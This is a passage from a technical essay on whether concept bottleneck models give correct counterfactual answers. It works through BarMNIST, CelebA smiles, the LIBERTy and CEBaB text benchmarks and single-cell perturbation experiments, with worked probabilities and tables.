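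Epidemiologists call this problem multiple versions of a treatment. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman (2008) argue that the title question is too vague to have a definite answer. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less or taking up smoking, and these have different effects on how long they live, even if they end up at the same weight.

Multiple versions of a concept also complicate the consistency rule, under which the observed outcome for someone who smiled is his outcome "had he smiled". The rule holds if "had he smiled" means the smile he gave. But if it means a broad smile and he smiled politely, his photograph does not show that outcome.

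The label head in the report's main example outputs "attractive" for any smile, so the kind of smile makes no difference. But there is also more than one way of not smiling. Suppose that 80 per cent of unsmiling people have relaxed faces and 20 per cent are grimacing, and that 20 per cent of the relaxed group and 70 per cent of the grimacing group have high cheekbones. The overall rate of high cheekbones is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3, as before. If every smiling man relaxed his face, however, only 20 per cent would have high cheekbones and keep the label "attractive". The earlier figure of 30 per cent applies if a fifth of them grimaced and the rest relaxed.

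### Specifying the change or averaging over its versions

The most direct reply is to ask a more precise question. A designer can replace "smile" with "polite smile" and "broad smile", and each concept then has a definite value for the man in the example. An experimenter does the same by telling participants exactly what expression to make. An auditor who cannot say what it would mean to change an applicant's gender can instead ask what would happen if the application had a different name, which anyone can change.

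Concepts could be refined forever, since even broad smiles differ in how long they last and how many teeth they show. Hernán advises stopping once the remaining differences no longer matter for the outcome. In a CBM, a difference matters only if it affects the scores that the label head receives. If the label head uses only smile and gender, and the encoder gives every smile the same score, the effect of a broad smile on the cheekbones is irrelevant. Adding finer concepts requires more labeling and makes each combination rarer in the data.

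The other common reply is to keep the question and average over the versions. *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) explains what this average means. It is the effect of giving each person a version drawn at random, with the frequencies found among comparable people who had the treatment. Estimating it from ordinary data requires accounting for anything that affects both the version and the outcome. If young people smile more broadly and also have higher cheekbones for other reasons, the difference between 40 and 80 per cent is partly due to age.

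An average of this kind has a definite value only for a particular population. In the example, it is 60 per cent high cheekbones. Among celebrities photographed at a premiere, 80 per cent of smiles might be broad, and the average would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72 per cent, even though each kind of smile has the same effect on the face in both groups. A model trained on one group could therefore give the wrong answer for the other.

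The average is also harder to interpret for one man. If both smiles are equally likely, the probability that he would have been "attractive" is 0.5, even though either smile would have determined the result. If he smiles politely nine times out of ten, 0.1 would be a better figure. One could also ask which smile he would have given on that occasion. A structural causal model can make the kind of smile a variable with its own equation, which might depend on his mood and on who is holding the camera. The question then has one answer, but the designer needs information about the man that a single photograph is unlikely to contain.

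Judea Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, rejects the demand for a precise intervention. He takes the effect of obesity to be how lifespan responds to obesity in a causal model, which makes sense even if nobody can change a person's weight without changing something else. This works when the outcome depends on the named variable itself. If cheekbones depended only on whether someone smiles, what caused the smile would not matter. But if they depend on how broadly the person smiles, an equation with a yes-or-no smile is missing an input, which the model has to include or treat as an unobserved factor.

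Continuous scores can determine which version of a concept a counterfactual refers to without anyone noticing. An encoder may well give polite smiles lower scores than broad ones because polite smiles are harder to detect. A user who enters the 95th percentile for "smile" is then probably asking about a broad, unmistakable smile, although the interface labels the concept only "smile".

A score that separates polite from broad smiles can count as leaky under the definition of task leakage, because it may predict the task label better than the yes-or-no concept does. A Minimal CBM would push both kinds of smile towards the same score of 3. The score would then match the annotators' label more closely, but it would lose a distinction that a user might need to say which smile she means.

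## What experiments show about disagreement and its cost

Even a user who has said exactly which smile she means cannot check the model's answer against an ordinary photograph, because it shows a person only with the expression they had. Researchers have therefore built artificial datasets from equations they wrote themselves, so they can calculate what would have happened in each case. They have also looked for partial checks on real data.

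### Digits, colours and bars

Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on BarMNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has three yes-or-no features: whether the digit is high (5 to 9) or low (0 to 4), which of two colours it has, and whether there is a bar at the top. The features and the label arise as follows:

- **Digit:** half of the digits are high.
- **Colour:** it is 1 or 0, and matches the digit (1 for high, 0 for low) in 60 per cent of images. The two share an unobserved factor, but neither affects the other.
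- **Bar:** the digit affects it. There is a bar in 90 per cent of images with a high digit and 10 per cent of images with a low one.
- **Label:** it is 1 if the digit and colour do not match, if there is a bar, or both. Random noise then flips one label in ten.

The equation for the bar has three unobserved factors. With probability 0.9 (U₁ = 1), the bar follows the digit, except that one time in 18 (U₂ = 1) it does the reverse. Otherwise (U₁ = 0), a coin toss (U₃) decides. Both the published equation and Hwang and colleagues' May 2025 draft have U₂ in place of U₃ in the last term. This is probably a misprint, because both versions give U₃ a probability of 0.5 and never use it.

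A label head that follows the labelling rule without the noise outputs 1 for an image with a high digit, colour 0 and a bar. A user asks what it would have output if the digit had been low. An override changes the digit and keeps the bar. The digit and colour now match, but the bar alone is enough for a label of 1, so the override predicts 1 with certainty.

The true answer takes the usual three steps:

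1. **Abduction:** the bar either followed the digit, which has a probability of 0.9 × 17/18 = 0.85, or came from the coin toss, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Given that there is a bar, the coin toss produced it with a probability of 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06.
2. **Action:** the digit becomes low.
3. **Prediction:** the colour stays at 0. A bar that followed the digit disappears, and a bar from the coin toss stays. The label head outputs 1 only if the bar stays, so the probability of a 1 is about 0.06.

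The next table repeats the calculation for every kind of image, with the digit switched to its opposite value. The range in the last column comes from the same argument as the range for the smiling man's cheekbones. Both this range and the 0.06 depend on the assumption that the image reveals no more about the unobserved factors than the three features do.

| Original image | Share of images | Override | True probability of label 1 | Range the data allow |
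|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit and colour match | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| high digit, colour 0, bar | 18% | 1 | 0.06 | 0 to 0.11 |
| high digit, colour 0, no bar | 2% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| low digit, colour 1, no bar | 18% | 0 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1 |
| low digit, colour 1, bar | 2% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |

Overrides are right for 60 per cent of images and badly wrong for most of the rest. If every high digit became low, overrides predict that 96 per cent of those images would get label 1, but the true figure is 64 per cent. If every low digit became high, overrides predict 64 per cent, but the true figure is 96 per cent. Pooling the two groups hides these opposite errors, because both the predicted and the true figure are then 80 per cent.

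Hwang and colleagues conclude that no estimate from observed data can capture the true answer for a model that uses the bar, which is correct about the exact value. But for the image in the example, the data and the causal graph together limit the probability that the output would have stayed the same to between 0 and 0.11, so one could tell the user that it would very probably have changed. The two small groups in the table are the only ones for which the data don't narrow the probability at all.

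The experiment used four trained models whose label heads received different features. On the question about the digit, the model with all three features had a large error, as the theory predicts. On the question about colour, all four models gave correct estimates, because colour affects neither of the other features.

These results show that an override can give the wrong answer about the world even when the model is accurate, but they do not include a case of two trained models disagreeing. Every combination of features occurs in BarMNIST, and the combination that the override produces in the example makes up 3 per cent of the images. Any accurate label head with all three features would therefore give the same wrong answer.

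### What an answerable model gives up

Hwang and colleagues also prove that giving a label head more features never makes more questions answerable. If the feature sets satisfy T₁ ⊆ T₂, then every question answerable with T₂ is also answerable with T₁. This follows from their test, because any subset of a permitted set of inputs is also permitted. Extra features can improve accuracy, however, so a designer may have to choose between higher accuracy and more answerable questions.

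The equations for BarMNIST determine the best possible accuracy with each set of features. With all three features, only the label noise causes errors, so the best possible accuracy is 0.90.

With digit and colour, the head can determine the label apart from noise in the 40 per cent of images where the two differ, so its accuracy there is 0.9. In the others it can only predict from the digit whether there is a bar, and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The highest possible overall accuracy is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.82, or about 0.85.

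A head that receives the bar and the digit reaches 0.9 accuracy on the half of the images that have a bar. On the other half, the label depends on whether the colour matches the digit, and the head does not receive the colour. It does best by assuming they match, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The overall limit is therefore 0.74. A similar calculation gives a limit of 0.69 for the digit alone.

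| Features the label head uses | Best attainable accuracy (derived) | Answerable questions, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| digit, colour and bar | 0.90 | 5 |
| digit and colour | 0.85 | 7 |
| bar and digit | 0.74 | 5 |
| digit | 0.69 | 7 |

Hwang and colleagues plot the accuracy of their trained models and describe the model with all three features as the best and the one with only the digit as the worst, which matches these limits. But they list the bar-and-digit model before the digit-and-colour model. If that order reflects accuracy, the equations do not explain it, even with the bar equation as printed. Leakage is one possible cause. They trained the encoder and the label head together, so information about colour could have leaked into the bar or digit score and raised the bar-and-digit model's accuracy above 0.74.

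According to the derived figures, dropping the bar lowers accuracy by about 5 points and lets the model answer every question, while dropping the colour lowers accuracy by 16 points and doesn't let it answer any more questions. So the theorem does not mean that every sacrifice of accuracy makes a model easier to question. Sometimes a model can answer an extra question with no further loss of accuracy. Hwang and colleagues note that a label head that already uses only smile and gender can answer questions about gender as well as smiling.

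The loss of accuracy is larger in their second version of BarMNIST, where the model has to predict whether the digit is high and the bar affects the colour. The colour is 1 if there is a bar or a coin toss comes up heads, and then flips with probability 0.1. The digit is high if there is a bar or the colour is 1, again with a 0.1 probability of flipping. A label head that uses both features can reach an accuracy of 0.90. To answer questions about the bar, it has to ignore the colour, which lowers the limit to 0.74 because without a bar the digit is as likely to be high as low.

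Suppose an image has a bar and colour 1, and a user asks what the output would have been without the bar. A head with both features predicts "high" with certainty under the override, although the true probability is 0.5. The data and the graph limit that probability to between 0.44 and 0.56. A designer might well prefer to keep the 16 points of accuracy and report this range, but she would have to assume that the bar and the colour share no hidden cause. The approach of Hwang and colleagues does not require that assumption.

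### Faces, where nobody knows the answer

Hwang and colleagues tested whether their CelebA models would have predicted higher attractiveness for people if they had smiled. One model's label head used smile and gender. Two comparison models also used high cheekbones, and one of those used an open mouth as well. The first model consistently predicted higher attractiveness with a smile, while the other two often predicted no increase. Hwang and colleagues take the first model's result as a sign that their approach works, since it agrees with common sense.

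CelebA can't be used to confirm the answers, because it doesn't show how the same person would have looked with a different expression. The smiling versions in the paper are illustrations generated by GPT-4o. Common sense is also a poor substitute for a true answer. It may help predict what people find attractive, but the question is what a model would have output, and a model can respond to smiles in ways that nobody would find sensible, which an auditor would want to know about.

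The difference between the models may also have a simple cause. All three have linear label heads. If smile and gender are the only inputs, the weight on the smile reflects everything associated with both smiling and attractiveness. If cheekbones and an open mouth are inputs too, part of that weight shifts to them. If the smile then has a weight of 0 and high cheekbones 0.5, switching on the smile changes nothing, although a photograph of the same person smiling would often get a higher score because of the cheekbones. This fits the theory, but one would expect the same pattern whether or not the first model's answers were right.

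The first model's consistency is less impressive for a similar reason. If each concept enters a linear head as a single score, one weight determines whether a smile raises or lowers the output, so the direction is the same for every face.

### From rewritten reviews to known equations

Other researchers have tested concept-based explanations mainly on text. They often measure an explanation against the Causal Concept Effect, which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define it as

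E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

Here f(X) is the model's output, E is an average over the population, and do(C = c) means setting the concept to c by intervention. In the original face example, everyone would be "attractive" if everyone smiled, and 30 per cent would be if nobody did, so the effect of smiling is 0.7. Averaging the effects of overrides gives only 0.52, because overriding smiling leaves high cheekbones in place for the 48 per cent of people who have them now.

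An individual version of this effect compares the model's output for one input with its output for the counterfactual version of that input. For CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark of restaurant reviews, people wrote the counterfactuals by editing real reviews to change one concept, and researchers then ran the model on both texts. According to Toker and colleagues, many popular explanation methods estimated these effects poorly, often no better than a simple baseline that looked for another review with the right concept values.

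CEBaB tests how a model responds when an annotator edits a restaurant review. The result for each pair is exact because both texts exist. The diner might not have written the edited review, though, since someone who had enjoyed the food less might also have been harsher about the service. Changing only the remarks about food is closer to an override than to a change in the diner's experience. The reviews are also short, and the benchmark covers only four concepts.

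*LIBERTy* uses equations instead of the annotators. Toker and colleagues built three datasets: interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Each dataset has at least eight concepts. An equation computes each concept's value from its causes and a random number, and GPT-4o then writes the text from these values, a template and details about an invented author.

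To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, keep all the random numbers the same, and recompute its descendants. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same template and author. They turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words so the two texts do not differ by chance. If an applicant's gender affects her education in the equations, changing the gender can also change the education that her statement describes.

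The experiments used two scores. Error distance measures how far the estimated effect is from the true one and is 0 for a perfect explanation. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on an output, and is 1 for a perfect explanation.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
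| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the network's activations (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On CEBaB, rewriting by a language model had been the best method. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because human editors wrote the answers and language models are good at imitating them. If so, the ranking of methods depends partly on which kind of change the benchmark uses as the truth. The texts in *LIBERTy* are also longer, averaging over 300 words, which may have made rewriting harder. The prompt for the rewriting method told the language model to let a concept's effects change too, so the difference is not simply one between overrides and changes in the world. But the prompt could not supply the random numbers or the size of the effects.

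Toker and colleagues did not test any CBMs, but their data would suit such a test. One could train a CBM on the labelled concepts, override them, and compare the resulting output with the model's output for the counterfactual text.

They trained three networks of different designs on texts from the same source and measured how much each network's output changed when a concept changed, so their data do show something about disagreement between predictors. Each score below is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all possible labels.

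| | Nurse's race | Nurse's gender | Nurse's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| True effect in the equations | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

Qwen-2.5 responded to race about twice as strongly as DeBERTa-v3. All three networks read the same pairs of texts, so the difference comes from the networks and not from uncertainty about the nurses. The networks may also differ in their ordinary predictions, so this is not a strict case of observationally equivalent models giving different answers.

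Toker and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, which they did not train on the task, often responded weakly to race, gender and age, and they suspect that its developers had trained it to do so. In the nurse data, however, it responded to race more strongly than any other model they tested. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these findings may not apply to current ones.

The equations in *LIBERTy* are not meant to describe real nurses or applicants, and they determine the true answers only for a world that follows them. In BarMNIST, one could rewrite the equation for the bar without changing how common each image is, and the true answer in the example could then be anything from 0 to 0.11. A method that does well on such a benchmark has recovered the designer's account of how individual cases respond, and another account may fit the same data.

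### Cells before and after treatment

In biology, researchers can check a model's counterfactuals against real outcomes by treating some cells and leaving similar ones untreated. Andersson and colleagues tested scCBGM this way. The model edits a cell's treatment while keeping a record of the cell's other distinguishing features. One dataset contains about 24,000 immune cells, some treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response.

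The model had information on each cell's broad type and whether it had been treated, but not on which of 14 finer subtypes it belonged to. For each subtype, Andersson and colleagues removed the treated cells from the training data, edited the untreated ones to predict their response, and compared the predictions with the removed cells. The score is the distance between the predicted and measured populations, divided by the distance from the measured population to the closest one in the training data. A score below 1 means the prediction was better than copying that closest population.

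| Cell group | Standard concept bottleneck generative model | scCBGM | scCBGM with flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cells | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| CD4 T cells | 2.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| CD8 T cells | 1.91 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Dendritic cells | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Natural killer cells | 1.27 | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| CD14 monocytes | 7.21 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| FCGR3A monocytes | 9.51 | 1.85 | 1.21 |

Flow matching generates data by gradually transforming random noise, and here it uses scCBGM's concepts and record of the cell. The combination succeeded for five of the seven groups and failed for both kinds of monocyte, though one of the CD14 subtypes had only nine untreated cells to edit.

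On a second dataset, the task was to predict how four types of mouse immune cell respond to signalling proteins that the model had seen only with other cell types. The combination scored between 0.03 and 0.28. A conditional model without a concept bottleneck did about as well when it also used flow matching, so good predictions on this dataset are not evidence for the bottleneck itself.

These tests compare populations because nobody can measure the same cell twice. As Andersson and colleagues acknowledge, a good score therefore doesn't show that the prediction for any one cell is right. Suppose a gene is active in half of the cells of a subtype, with or without treatment. One model predicts that treatment changes nothing, and another predicts that it reverses the gene's state in every cell. Judged on that gene alone, both models predict the same population and get the same score. Comparing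 cells within hidden subtypes only partly solves this problem.

To test predictions for individual cells, Andersson and colleagues simulated three datasets of 20,000 cells with 5,000 genes each. They generated each test cell twice with the same random numbers, once with a concept off and once with it on. scCBGM's predictions were closer to the true second version than the standard model's, both with clean concept labels and when the researchers removed, duplicated or corrupted some of the labels.

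The simulator also assumes that each cell keeps its percentile for each gene when the concept changes, so an unusually high count stays unusually high. A different simulator could shuffle the percentiles and produce the same two populations, but it would change each cell's "true" counterfactual. Keeping the percentile is plausible for some genes, but the population data do not establish it.

### Whether separately trained models disagree

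None of these experiments measures how often separately trained CBMs give different answers about the same real photographs. Measuring this for overrides would be fairly easy. One could train ten CBMs on the same data from different random starting points, keep those with similar accuracy, apply the same overrides to each, and count how often the labels differ. Reporting common combinations of concepts separately from those that are rare or absent in the data would help, since the models should disagree mostly about the rare or absent ones.

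Networks can agree on an answer and still be wrong about the world. Accurate CBMs trained on BarMNIST would all predict that the label stays at 1 when the digit in the example becomes low, although the probability of this is only 0.06. Comparing networks can also miss a disagreement. For example, the two accounts that gave 0.3 and 0.5 for the smiling man contained the same label head and differed only in how his cheekbones would have changed.

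A test that uses only real inputs misses the same errors. Mayne and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help an observer predict a model's behaviour. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from real datasets. The models' own explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the observers' errors, though 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled every observer. Overrides in BarMNIST would score very well on such a test, because the model does output 1 when given a real image with a low digit, colour 0 and a bar. The override is wrong only as a prediction about the original image, which would probably have lost its bar under the change.

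Paired photographs of the same people with and without a smile would come closer to a true answer for faces. One could compare a CBM's output for the unsmiling photograph with its output for the smiling one after the smile concept is overridden. A posed expression may differ from the one the person would otherwise have had, and the lighting or head angle may change slightly. But the comparison would use a real face and the model's own output for it, neither of which CelebA can provide.
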